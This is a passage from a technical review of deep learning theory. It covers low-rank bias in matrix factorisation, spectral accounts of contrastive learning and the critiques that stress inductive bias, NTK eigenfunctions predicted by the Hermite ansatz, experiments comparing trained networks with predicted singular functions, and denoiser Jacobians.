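The product of the two singular values is 1 for every $w$. At $w=0$ both are 1, and the nuclear norm has its minimum of 2. At $w=10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the norm is about five times as large, but the matrix is much closer to rank one. Razin and Cohen prove that, with probability at least one half over the random starting weights, gradient descent sends $w$ towards infinity as the loss approaches zero. The rank-one matrix with entries $w$, 1, 1 and $1/w$ shows why. Its only error on the known entries is the $1/w$ in the corner, which shrinks as $w$ grows. Since every norm grows without limit along this path, minimizing a norm cannot explain the result.

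Li, Luo and Lyu replace the norm with a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning. They argue that gradient descent is generally equivalent to this procedure for two layers and vanishingly small starting weights. The procedure first finds a stationary point among rank-one matrices. If that point isn't a minimum of the full problem, it adds a small component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and continues with rank two. They also use the equivalence to build a counterexample to the 2017 conjecture. When every entry is visible and the loss is squared error, the greedy procedure produces the truncated decompositions in order. When entries are missing, each stage can change the directions found earlier, so the intermediate matrices need not be truncations of the final one. Because a greedy search doesn't backtrack, it is a heuristic for finding a low-rank matrix, with no general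 guarantee that the rank is the lowest possible.

For matrix factorization, the evidence favours low rank over any norm as the general description, although the two agree in many cases, including the simplified Barlow Twins loss. Razin and Cohen observed a similar preference for low rank in tensor factorization, where the data form an array with more than two indices and the model corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) later gave a theoretical account of this preference. However, tensor rank is defined differently, as the smallest number of simple product terms that add up to the array, so a low-rank solution there isn't a truncated SVD.

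## Do the eigenfunctions come from the data or from the architecture?

The theorems about contrastive learning describe the learned features using only the loss and the data, not the network's architecture. According to *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026), it is now a standard view that the various self-supervised losses all recover the leading eigenfunctions of one operator, which depends on how people make the altered copies. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues objected in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) that a theory that ignores architecture can't explain why the features are useful, because two encoders can have the same loss on the same data even when one is excellent for a later task and the other is useless.

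### Equal losses, unequal features

Their main example is artificial. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label in the later task depends on a weighted sum of the first 10. An altered copy keeps those 10 numbers and multiplies the other 40, which don't affect the label, by a random factor between 0 and 1. Because a positive factor never changes a sign, the original input can be recovered from any of its copies. An encoder can therefore give all copies of an input the same vector without favouring the 10 numbers that affect the label.

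| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Useful encoder that reaches the minimum | 4.939 | 100% |
| Useless encoder that reaches the minimum | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy. Penalizing large weights barely changes the network's loss but raises its accuracy by 15 points, so the training procedure matters as well as the architecture.

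Saunshi and colleagues prove that useless minimisers exist whenever the copies of different inputs never coincide. Replacing an encoder's vectors for all copies of an input with their average can't raise the loss. Shuffling these averages among the inputs, so that a cat may receive a lorry's vector, leaves the loss unchanged because it compares every input with every other on equal terms. But there are far more ways to shuffle than labellings a linear classifier on $d$ features can produce, so for some shuffles every linear classifier does little better than guessing. For a million equally common inputs, two equally common labels and 100 features, they calculate an error of at least 47%.

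The singular values are tied here, just as they are when a graph links each training photograph only to its own copies. With $N$ inputs, $N$ functions share the same singular value, so the leading $d$-dimensional subspace is not unique for any $d$ below $N$. HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee for linear probes divides by a quantity that is zero in this case, so it does not bound the error.

A small overlap between copies doesn't help much. If the best possible method for identifying the original input from a copy fails with probability $\tau$, then each of the first $d+1$ eigenvalues is at least about $1-2\tau$, provided $d$ is much smaller than the number of inputs. For $\tau=0.005$, these eigenvalues all lie between 0.99 and 1, so the gap between any two is at most 0.01. The guarantee divides the encoder's excess loss by the square of such a gap, which multiplies the excess loss by at least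 10,000.

Saunshi and colleagues tested how much real copies overlap using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to identify which of the 5,000 photographs in a class a copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies. This is good evidence that the copies of these particular photographs hardly overlap. It is weaker evidence against HaoChen and colleagues' assumption, which concerns the graph of all possible photographs, because a photograph of a bulldog is much easier to tell from 4,999 other dog photographs than from every possible photograph of a bulldog.

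Saunshi and colleagues used SimCLR's contrastive loss to train three image networks on CIFAR-10. These were a ResNet, which applies the same small filters all over the image, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. With SimCLR's usual alterations to the images, all three had similar accuracy at similar losses. Without random cropping and flipping, they differed more. In the most extreme test, the researchers replaced 16 pixels of every copy with a code that identified the original photograph. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached much lower losses than the ResNet, but their features were almost useless for recognising the class. The ResNet did not use the code and recognised the class well, even though its loss was far from the minimum.

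They found a similar pattern in news articles on four topics. An encoder that averages word vectors, ignoring word order, reached about 90% accuracy with every kind of alteration they tried. A transformer failed with several of them, even where its contrastive loss was very low. The transformer failed when the copies were the two halves of an article, but did well once they allowed the full article as a third kind of copy. Overlap doesn't easily explain this, because adding the unaltered article makes overlap between different articles less likely.

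### Adding the architecture to the operator

One way to save the spectral description is to restrict it to functions that the architecture can express. Saunshi and colleagues do this for encoders that are linear in a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$. The spectral contrastive loss is still a factorisation error, but the matrix in it is now

$$P\,M\,P,$$

where $M$ is the scaled matrix of pair probabilities from HaoChen and colleagues' derivation, and $P$ replaces any function with the closest one that is linear in $\phi$. The optimal encoder spans the leading eigenvectors of this smaller matrix.

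This explains the success of the linear encoder in the artificial example. Each of the first 10 numbers is the same in every copy, so its eigenvalue is 1. For the other 40, two copies of an input have independent random factors, each with an average of $1/2$ and a mean square of $1/3$. The eigenvalue is the average product of the two factors divided by their mean square:

$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{1/3}=\frac34.$$

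The 10 numbers that matter therefore form the leading subspace for a linear encoder. If any function is allowed, $2^{50}$ independent functions tie at eigenvalue 1, one for each possible input. Restricting the encoder to linear functions breaks the tie, and in this example it happens to favour the label.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend the argument to nonlinear networks. They say that a network can implement a cluster if it can output 1 on the cluster and 0 on all other data. The graph of altered copies may contain an enormous number of clusters, but an architecture may be able to implement only a few large groups of them. If these groups are of similar size and there are as many features as groups, a linear probe's error is at most roughly $\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that a positive pair falls in two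 different groups and $\beta$ measures how poorly even the best function available to the network splits a single group. In the artificial example, their guarantee for linear encoders covers labels that depend on one of the unaltered numbers, and their guarantee for ReLU networks covers labels that depend on all of them together.

They also tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that it could implement only a small number of clusters. But the theorem applies only when the number of features equals the number of groups. If there are more features than groups, a restricted network may use the extra features for irrelevant functions and still omit a useful one.

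A list of features also defines a kernel, $k(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, so the operator in these results effectively depends on a kernel as well as the data. The contrastive kernel that Simon and colleagues derived for wide networks does the same, but it favours some functions over others without excluding any. This is more realistic for large networks, which can express almost any function but learn some much faster than others.

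### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Simon and colleagues used, measures how training on one input affects the output on another. For a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and a single output, it is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x').$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$ lists how much the output on $x'$ changes with each weight. A training step that raises the output on $x'$ moves the weights along this gradient, and $\Theta(x,x')$ tells us how much the output on $x$ rises as a result. With squared error and small steps, the outputs follow

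$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the training examples.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) explains that the kernel stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide, which is the lazy regime. The equation is then linear, and we can solve it separately for each eigenvector of the table of values $\Theta(x_i,x_j)$. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so it halves every 0.69 units of time if $\lambda=1$ and every 69 units if $\lambda=0.01$. This spectral bias comes from the kernel, whereas the S-curves of linear networks arise because small weights take time to grow.

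With many training examples, the eigenvectors approach the kernel's eigenfunctions. Any kernel's eigenfunctions depend on both the kernel and the data distribution, and here the kernel comes from the architecture. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, give a one-dimensional example. If a kernel changes slowly over the range of the data, its eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials for Gaussian inputs and to Legendre polynomials for inputs spread evenly over an interval.

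In the lazy regime, the labels don't affect the eigenfunctions. They determine only how much of each one the network needs to learn.

### Predicting eigenfunctions from the covariance

We usually can't write down a kernel's eigenfunctions for real data. Karkada and colleagues propose an approximation, the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, for kernels that don't change when we rotate both inputs together. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution.) The NTK of a wide, fully connected network has this property, but the NTK of a convolutional network generally doesn't, because a convolutional network treats nearby pixels differently from distant ones.

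The recipe begins with a PCA of the inputs. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along the $i$th principal direction, and let $z_i$ be the coordinate in that direction, rescaled to variance 1. For each choice of whole numbers $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots$, the ansatz predicts an eigenfunction and its eigenvalue:

$$\varphi_\alpha(x)=\prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad \lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

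Here $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$, with $h_0=1$, $h_1(z)=z$ and $h_2(z)=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, and $|\alpha|$ is the total degree. The coefficients $c_\ell$ come from expanding the kernel, for inputs of typical length, as the series $\sum_{\ell\ge 0} c_\ell(x^\top x')^\ell/\ell!$.

The eigenfunctions depend only on the covariance of the data. The architecture affects the kernel only through the coefficients $c_\ell$, which set how strongly the kernel favours simple functions over complicated ones.

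A one-dimensional case shows why Hermite polynomials appear. A kernel that is wide compared with the data acts like an inner product of the features $1, x, x^2, \dots$, each with a much smaller weight than the one before. The constant has the largest weight, so it becomes the first eigenfunction, and $x$ becomes the second. The third comes from $x^2$, but eigenfunctions must be uncorrelated, so we subtract the part of $x^2$ that overlaps with the constant. For Gaussian data this leaves $x^2-1$, up to scale, and repeating the procedure gives the rest of the Hermite polynomials.

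Take a two-dimensional example with Gaussian data, a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. For the kernel use $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ with $\sigma^2=10$, for which $c_\ell$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^{2\ell}$. Each factor of $z_1$ then multiplies the eigenvalue by $1/10$, and each factor of $z_2$ multiplies it by $0.05/10$. This case also has an exact solution to compare with. Relative to the constant function, the largest eigenvalues are:

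| Eigenfunction | Predicted eigenvalue | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| $h_2(z_1)$ | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| $z_2$ | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| $h_3(z_1)$ | 0.001 | 0.00059 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.0005 | 0.00042 |

The errors grow with the degree, but the order is right. A curved function of the strong direction comes before the simplest function of the weak one. PCA would pick $z_1$ and $z_2$ as its two features, while neither of the kernel's two leading functions after the constant depends on $z_2$.

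Changing either the data or the kernel can reverse this order. If the second variance rises to 0.2, $z_2$ has a predicted eigenvalue of 0.02 and moves ahead of $h_2(z_1)$. It also moves ahead with the original data and a wider kernel. For $\sigma^2=40$, the predicted eigenvalues are about 0.0013 for $z_2$ and 0.0006 for $h_2(z_1)$. So in this setting the data determine the functions, and the data and the architecture together determine their order.

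Karkada and colleagues prove the ansatz for Gaussian data in two limits, one where the kernel above becomes very wide and one where the coefficients $c_\ell$ fall off very fast. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, prove the eigenvalue formula for polynomial kernels and Gaussian data in another limit, where the variance spreads over more and more directions as the dimension grows. If the variance in the $j$th direction falls off as $1/j^a$, their proof covers $a\le1$. For steeper decay, a few directions hold most of the variance, and the known bounds confirm the formula only up to constant factors.

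Real images aren't Gaussian, so Karkada and colleagues tested the ansatz on CIFAR-5m (millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet. In four combinations of kernel and dataset, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those they computed numerically. They compared the eigenfunctions by the spans of groups with similar eigenvalues, so the test supports the predicted order of the groups, but not the prediction for each function within them.

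They also predicted how the error of kernel regression, which fits the data with a fixed kernel, falls as the training set grows. The predictions required the covariance and an estimate of how much of each Hermite polynomial the target contains, but not the kernel's table of similarities. They were accurate for several kernels, on both artificial targets and the real labels.

The ansatz fails when the kernel is too narrow for the data. For some kernels, including the NTK of ReLU networks, it gets worse when the variance is concentrated in a few directions. It also needs data that look roughly Gaussian along each direction. The theory agreed best with results on CIFAR-5m, followed by SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and then tabular data. It therefore works best on the most complicated datasets, contrary to what one might expect.

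Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, in a setting where the features change substantially and the kernel isn't fixed. Each network was trained on a single Hermite polynomial, and the time it took to reach an error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the predicted eigenvalue. By this scaling, $h_2(z_1)$ in the two-dimensional example would take about three times as long to learn as $z_1$, compared with ten times for a fixed kernel. So the ansatz predicts which polynomials take longer to learn, even where the fixed-kernel theory's times are wrong. But each network had only one target, so the experiment doesn't show that a single network trained on a mixture learns the polynomials one after another.

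### When the features change during training

In practical networks, the kernel usually changes during training. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives, in a simplified model, that the kernel's rate of change either vanishes as the network grows or keeps pace with the loss, depending on the scaling. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that the leading eigendirections of the NTK come to align with the target. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) found that, in a network trained on the superconducting properties of materials, the trained kernel had most of its spectral weight in a few leading directions. Together, these results suggest that the labels influence the eigenfunctions of a trained kernel, though they have no influence on a fixed one.

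Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, work out exactly how this happens in a simple case. The inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in all $d$ directions, and the target depends on only one of them, $w^*$, through a function with a linear component. A two-layer network takes a single large gradient step on its first layer. They study the kernel formed by the hidden features, which isn't the NTK but changes for the same reason. Before the step it is some kernel $k_0$, and afterwards it is very close to

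$$k_1(x,x')=k_0\bigl(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\;\Gamma^{1/2}x'\bigr),\qquad \Gamma=A\,I+B\,w^*w^{*\top}.$$

The new kernel is the old one applied to inputs stretched along $w^*$. The constant $B$ grows with the step size, and for moderately large steps $A$ stays close to 1.

The eigenvalues of $k_1$ are the same as those of $k_0$ on a dataset stretched in this way, so learning features has the same effect on the spectrum as giving the data more variance in the direction that matters for the task. In a ReLU network, linear functions start with eigenvalue $1/(4d)$. After the step, the linear function along $w^*$ has eigenvalue $(A+B)/(4d)$, and those perpendicular to it have $A/(4d)$. With $B=9$ and $A$ near 1, the eigenvalue along $w^*$ is about ten times as large as the others.

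The step also changes the eigenfunctions. Before it, the top eigenfunction depends only on the length of the input. Afterwards, it also contains a small amount of a quadratic function of the coordinate along $w^*$. Lobo and colleagues confirmed numerically that this share grows with $B$. Further down the spectrum, the eigenfunctions change less and the eigenvalues fall off at the same rate as before.

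They also compared regression using $k_1$ with a two-layer network of 400 neurons. As the training set grew, the network's error approached the kernel's, even though the kernel used the true direction $w^*$ and the network had to find it. The theory covers only one training step of a two-layer network on Gaussian data with a single relevant direction. Longer training of deeper networks could change the kernel in ways that a simple stretch doesn't describe.

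### Structure that PCA can't detect

The Hermite ansatz uses only the covariance of the inputs, but data can have structure that doesn't show up in the covariance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Each data point is random noise plus two hidden signals, $\lambda$ along a direction $u$ and $\nu$ along a direction $v$. In the paper's main example, $\lambda$ is Gaussian, and $\nu$ is $-\sqrt2$ if $|\lambda|$ is less than about $0.67$ and $+\sqrt2$ otherwise. So $\lambda$ determines $\nu$ exactly, but the two are uncorrelated because $\nu$ depends only on the size of $\lambda$ and not its sign.

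The model also shrinks the data along $v$ until the variance there matches that of pure noise. The points still form two groups along $v$, centred at about $-0.82$ and $0.82$, but the covariance matrix looks the same as if $v$ were an ordinary noise direction. PCA can therefore find $u$, which has extra variance, but not $v$.

An autoencoder is trained to compress an input and reconstruct it. The simplest version has one hidden neuron with weight vector $w$ and, ignoring scale factors, outputs $w\,\sigma(w^\top x)$. If $\sigma$ is linear, minimising the squared reconstruction error gives PCA, by the Eckart–Young theorem, and the neuron learns only $u$. With a suitable nonlinearity, the same neuron learns a mixture of $u$ and $v$.

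Conde Mendes and colleagues explain this by following gradient descent from a random start, where $w$ has only a tiny overlap with either direction. The overlap with $u$ grows exponentially because of the extra variance. As it grows, a term in the loss that depends on the average of $\lambda^2\nu$ begins to push $w$ towards $v$. The dependence between the signals keeps this average from being zero, since $\nu$ is positive exactly when $\lambda^2$ is large, so learning $u$ helps the neuron learn $v$.

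Whether this works depends on the nonlinearity. In the example above, ReLU and several smooth alternatives recover $v$, but tanh doesn't, because it is an odd function and the term with $\lambda^2\nu$ drops out of its loss. If the lowest-order non-zero average is instead that of $\lambda^3\nu$, tanh can recover $v$ and ReLU can't.

The linear autoencoder always has lower reconstruction error than the nonlinear ones, on both training and new data. But its features do no better than chance on the later task of telling which side of the origin a point lies on along $v$, while those of the successful nonlinear autoencoders do considerably better. This reverses the result in Saunshi and colleagues' artificial example, where the linear encoder had higher loss but more useful features. So neither a low loss nor a simple architecture reliably indicates useful features.

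This result rules out the SVD of the raw inputs as a general description of what networks learn, even when the loss is plain reconstruction error. It also shows a limit of the Hermite ansatz, which would give the linear function along $v$ the same eigenvalue as any noise direction. A decomposition over nonlinear functions of the input remains possible, because it can depend on more than the covariance. The analysis covers only a single hidden neuron, and Conde Mendes and colleagues leave wider networks and other self-supervised losses as open questions.

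## Do trained networks match the predicted functions when these can be computed?

Testing the theory directly requires training a network and separately computing the singular functions without it. The singular functions can be computed when the data form a table small enough for standard linear algebra, or when the operator comes from a problem with a known exact solution. In the clearest test using a small table, networks trained with an ordinary self-supervised loss came close to the predicted subspace but did not reach it.

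### The abalone experiment

Zhai and colleagues used the public abalone dataset, which has a few physical measurements for each of about 4,000 shellfish. Each animal's context is one of its 30 nearest neighbours by these measurements, chosen at random. The dataset is small enough to write out the operator $TT^*$ as a matrix. They then computed its top 128 eigenfunctions exactly with kernel PCA, which finds a kernel's leading eigenfunctions by linear algebra.

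For comparison, they trained fully connected networks on the same neighbour pairs with the VICReg loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. They varied the width and the number of hidden layers, trained every network for the same number of epochs, and averaged the results for each size over 15 random starts.

Two scores measure how closely the learned features match the predicted functions. The first uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of learned features that correlate best with combinations of the predicted functions. The score is the average of the squared correlations, and it equals 1 if the two sets span the same subspace. The second score compares each animal's 10 nearest neighbours in the two representations. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. At the best network sizes, the CCA score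 reached about 0.9. The neighbour score exceeded 0.8, which means that the two representations shared about nine neighbours out of ten.

Zhai and colleagues point out that neighbour scores in earlier work, which compared different trained models, are usually below 0.2. The contrast with the abalone experiment is less impressive than it sounds, because both representations in that experiment came from the same list of neighbours and would be expected to place similar points close together.

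Zhai and colleagues tried training networks with 128 outputs, but the outputs usually spanned fewer than 128 dimensions, a known problem called dimension collapse. A network whose features span only 100 dimensions can't have a CCA score above $100/128$, or about 0.78. They therefore trained networks with 512 outputs and reduced these to 128 with the Rayleigh–Ritz procedure, which picks out the combinations that are most stable between neighbours. The score of 0.9 therefore shows that 512 learned features nearly contain the top 128 functions, but a network with only 128 outputs might not find them.

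CCA gives the same score after a rotation or any other invertible linear change, so it can't show whether a network recovers the separate functions or their order. It also weights all 128 functions equally, so a score of 0.9 could mean that the network captures about 90% of the variance of every function, or that it captures 115 functions perfectly and misses 13, which might include important ones.

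The four-input example shows how misleading equal weights can be. Without the constant, the predicted pair of functions could be animal–vehicle and cat–dog. A network that learns animal–vehicle and car–van then gets a CCA score of 0.5, although it is just as good as the prediction, because cat–dog and car–van have equal singular values. A network that learns cat–dog and car–van also scores 0.5, although it misses the most important function. The squared singular values of the learned functions add up to 0.40 for the first network and 0.08 for the second.

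### Why larger networks matched less well

With three hidden layers, agreement was highest at a width of 512 neurons and fell for wider networks. Adding layers increased agreement at first, then made no difference or reduced it.

A wider network can represent everything that a narrower one can, so the decline can't come from a lack of suitable functions. Zhai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are harder to train and end up further from the optimum after the same number of epochs. This is plausible, and training the larger networks for longer and comparing their final losses would test it. Alternatively, the optimizer's settings may have suited some widths better than others.

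They argue more broadly that once a network is large enough to match the top functions closely, making it larger brings diminishing returns, and further progress has to come from better contexts. The experiment is a narrow basis for this claim, because it shows agreement levelling off for one small table with a hand-made context and a fixed number of features. A larger language model usually has more features as well, so its target subspace grows along with the network.

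In a second experiment, Zhai and colleagues used a trained network's features to estimate the top 256 eigenvalues of $TT^*$, which lie between 0 and 1. The network had a single layer of 20,000 hidden neurons and 512 outputs. They ran the experiment on three datasets, with 60 neighbours as the context. The average errors were 0.088 for abalone, 0.131 for fifa and 0.177 for kings_county. On all three, the estimated eigenvalues fell off faster than the true ones.

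That would be expected if the learned features leave out part of the leading subspace. Apart from sampling error, the Rayleigh–Ritz procedure can only underestimate eigenvalues, and it does so when the correct functions lie partly outside the span of the features. A lack of data doesn't seem to be the main cause, because on abalone a random subset of 600 animals gave the same error as the full training set. Zhai and colleagues again mention optimization, but their main explanation is the architecture. The network in effect learns a mixture of the neighbour context and its own bias toward certain functions, much as the contrastive kernel of a wide network combines the two.

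It is harder to say how far these results carry over to large networks. Nearest-neighbour contexts are easy to handle because each row of the table has only a few dozen non-zero entries, and standard solvers can process very large tables of that kind. Nobody can list all the possible crops of photographs or passages of text, so any comparison using those contexts has to approximate the operator. Simon and colleagues did this for a ResNet, and their prediction captured only a little over half of the learned span.

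### Networks trained to output the functions

A mismatch could also arise because a network can't represent the predicted functions well. One can test this by training networks explicitly to compute singular functions on problems with known answers. Success would show that networks can represent these functions, though not that ordinary training finds them.

Ryu, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, NeuralSVD, in *Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation*. It minimises the squared error of a low-rank approximation, as the spectral contrastive loss does, and uses nesting to order the functions. In the version that worked best on physics problems, each function has its own network, which learns only what the earlier networks have not captured.

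Ryu and colleagues' main test was a hydrogen atom confined to a plane, for which quantum mechanics gives the eigenfunctions exactly. After rescaling, the eigenvalues are 1, $1/9$, $1/25$ and $1/49$, shared by one, three, five and seven functions respectively. The researchers trained 16 small networks to find all 16 functions. Because some functions share an eigenvalue, the researchers rotated the learned functions within each group to line them up with the textbook ones before comparing. The results matched the true functions reliably, with errors about ten times smaller than those of two earlier methods, SpIN and NeuralEF.

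A second problem, the two-dimensional harmonic oscillator, also tested what happens when a network has more outputs than there are functions to learn. Ryu and colleagues shifted the eigenvalues so that exactly 28 were positive, then trained a network to output 55 functions. In theory, the 27 surplus outputs should shrink to zero, and after training they were almost zero.

NeuralSVD was also applied to real data, where it had to find photographs that match a hand-drawn sketch. Each training pair is a sketch and a photograph of the same class, such as cats. The exact singular functions are unknown, but the way the pairs are made limits how many can have nonzero singular values. If the sketch and photograph have nothing in common except their class, the density ratio has at most one term per class, including the constant term. The dataset has 125 classes, so at most 124 singular values besides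 the constant term's can be nonzero.

The results fit this limit. Ryu and colleagues trained a network with 512 features. Searching for matching photographs worked almost as well with the first 128 features as with all 512, but very poorly with only the last 128. When they trained the same network without nesting, so that the features had no order, a subset of its features performed in between. But nesting by itself pushes information towards the first features, so the experiment is only a loose test of the predicted number.

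*Spectral Neural Networks*, by Li, Sonthalia and García Trillos (2026), tests the case closest to an SVD of the data manifold. They drew 8,196 random points from a sphere, linked nearby points into a graph, and trained a network with one hidden layer to factorise a matrix with the same eigenvectors as the graph's Laplacian. As the number of points grows, these eigenvectors approach the eigenfunctions of the sphere's Laplace–Beltrami operator. The first four eigenfunctions are a constant and the three coordinates of a point on the sphere.

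| Method | Points | Mean squared error against the sphere's true functions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard eigensolver on the graph | Training points | 0.0295 |
| Trained network | Training points | 0.0191 |
| Trained network | 8,196 new points | 0.0169 |

Surprisingly, the network came closer to the sphere's functions than the graph's exact eigenvectors did. A likely reason is that the eigenvectors also contain irregularities from the random sample, which a smooth network partly averages out. If so, a network can fail to match the eigenvectors of its training matrix because it has learned functions closer to those of the underlying operator. The comparison allows for a rotation because the loss determines the functions only up to a rotation.

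Li and colleagues also proved that, for data on an $m$-dimensional manifold, a width proportional to $\epsilon^{-m}$ is enough for an error of about $\epsilon$, apart from a term for the number of raw coordinates. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this width by 4 on a sphere, but by about a million if $m=20$. These widths are upper bounds, and real networks may need far fewer neurons. Still, success on a sphere or a flat atom is weak evidence that a network of practical size can represent the leading functions for photographs.

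They prove that gradient descent can escape from the saddle points at wrong choices of eigenvectors when it adjusts the outputs directly. Like the earlier results on losses of this kind, their analysis leaves open whether gradient descent can escape when it adjusts a network's weights. In an experiment with 100 handwritten digits, a network that started near a saddle point behaved much as the theory for direct adjustment predicts.

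Another control tests how much the hidden layers have to learn. In *How deep is your network?*, Tabish, Leimkuhler and Klus (2025) study operators that describe how a system, such as a folding protein, changes over time. One of these, the Koopman operator, is an expectation operator whose input is the system's present state and whose context is its state a moment later. They left the hidden layers at their random starting weights and computed only the output layer, which takes a single eigenvalue calculation. This method was similar in accuracy to deep-learning methods and often needed only about a hundredth of the computation.

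The calculation that Tabish and colleagues use on abalone is essentially the Rayleigh–Ritz step that reduced 512 features to 128. On easy problems, that step can find the leading functions in a large set of random features, so some of the agreement on abalone may come from this last step and not from training. Applying the same step to an untrained network would show how much.

### Why a denoiser has a different basis for every image

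A different kind of test uses image denoisers, which estimate a clean image from one with random noise added. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, produce pictures by applying a denoiser repeatedly, starting from pure noise. The output that minimizes expected squared error for a noisy image $y$ is the average of the clean images $x$ that could have produced it, weighted by their probability given $y$.

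The tool for studying a denoiser $f$ is its Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. If the network uses ReLU neurons and has no additive constants, it acts on any one image as a single matrix. That matrix is the Jacobian $J(y)$, so $f(y)=J(y)\,y$. If it is symmetric, which is roughly true of trained denoisers, the output is a sum over its perpendicular unit eigenvectors $e_1,e_2,\dots$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$:

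$$f(y)=\lambda_1\,(e_1^\top y)\,e_1+\lambda_2\,(e_2^\top y)\,e_2+\dots$$

The denoiser splits the noisy image into patterns, multiplies each by a factor, and adds the results. A factor near 1 keeps a pattern, and a factor near 0 removes it as noise. Both the patterns and the factors depend on the image.

For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian has a simple meaning. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, then

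$$J(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y],$$

where the covariance is that of the clean images that could have produced $y$. Its eigenvectors are therefore the result of a PCA on those candidate images alone.

When the data are Gaussian, this reduces to ordinary PCA. The candidates vary along the same directions for every $y$, and a direction in which the clean data have variance $v$ gets the factor $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2=1$, the denoiser keeps 80% of the component along a direction with variance 4 and 20% along one with variance 0.25. If we treat the noisy image as the context, these factors are also the squared singular values of the expectation operator $T$ for the linear function along each direction, so the denoiser's basis agrees with the SVD of $T$.

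The best denoiser differs from PCA-based shrinkage once the data contain more than one kind of image. Suppose that half the images have variance 4 along a direction $u$ and none along another direction $v$, that the other half have variance 4 along $v$ and none along $u$, and that a third direction clearly reveals which kind an image is. Over the whole dataset, PCA gives a variance of 2 along both $u$ and $v$. With noise variance $\sigma^2=1$, the best denoiser that shrinks every image in the same way keeps two thirds of the noisy component along each direction, for a total squared error of about 1.33 in the two directions. A denoiser that first identifies the kind of image can keep 80% of the component along the direction in which that kind varies and remove the other component completely, which lowers the error to 0.8.

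A basis that changes with the image is thus different from a global SVD. A singular function of $T$ assigns a number to every possible image, whereas an eigenvector of the Jacobian is itself an image and describes how the denoiser treats images close to one particular $y$. The presence or absence of regular patterns in these eigenvectors therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the network's hidden features span the leading singular functions.

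### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, first asked whether what a denoiser learns depends on the particular training images. They used pairs of U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions. They trained the two networks in each pair on separate sets of face photographs with no image in common, then had both generate a face from the same starting noise.

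With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own training set. With 1,000, the generated faces were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any image in either set. Further tests of the effect used photographs of bedrooms and a second convolutional architecture.

This is strong evidence that, with enough data, the learned function depends on the distribution of faces and not on the sample. It doesn't show that the function is the best possible denoiser, because both networks had the same architecture and could share the same errors.

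Kadkhodaie and colleagues then computed the Jacobian's eigenvectors for a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces. The eigenvectors looked like waves that run along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas, with finer waves for smaller eigenvalues. They call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Since nobody knows the best denoiser for faces, they used artificial images to test whether the waves come from the data or from the network.

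In one set of images, smooth regions meet along smooth curves. Mathematicians had already worked out how fast the best denoiser's error on such images falls as the noise decreases, and which wave-like bases achieve that rate. At one level of smoothness tested, each tenfold cut in the noise variance should reduce the error by a factor of about 6.3. The trained networks came close to the predicted rates at the various levels of smoothness, and their eigenvectors were again waves that followed the boundaries.

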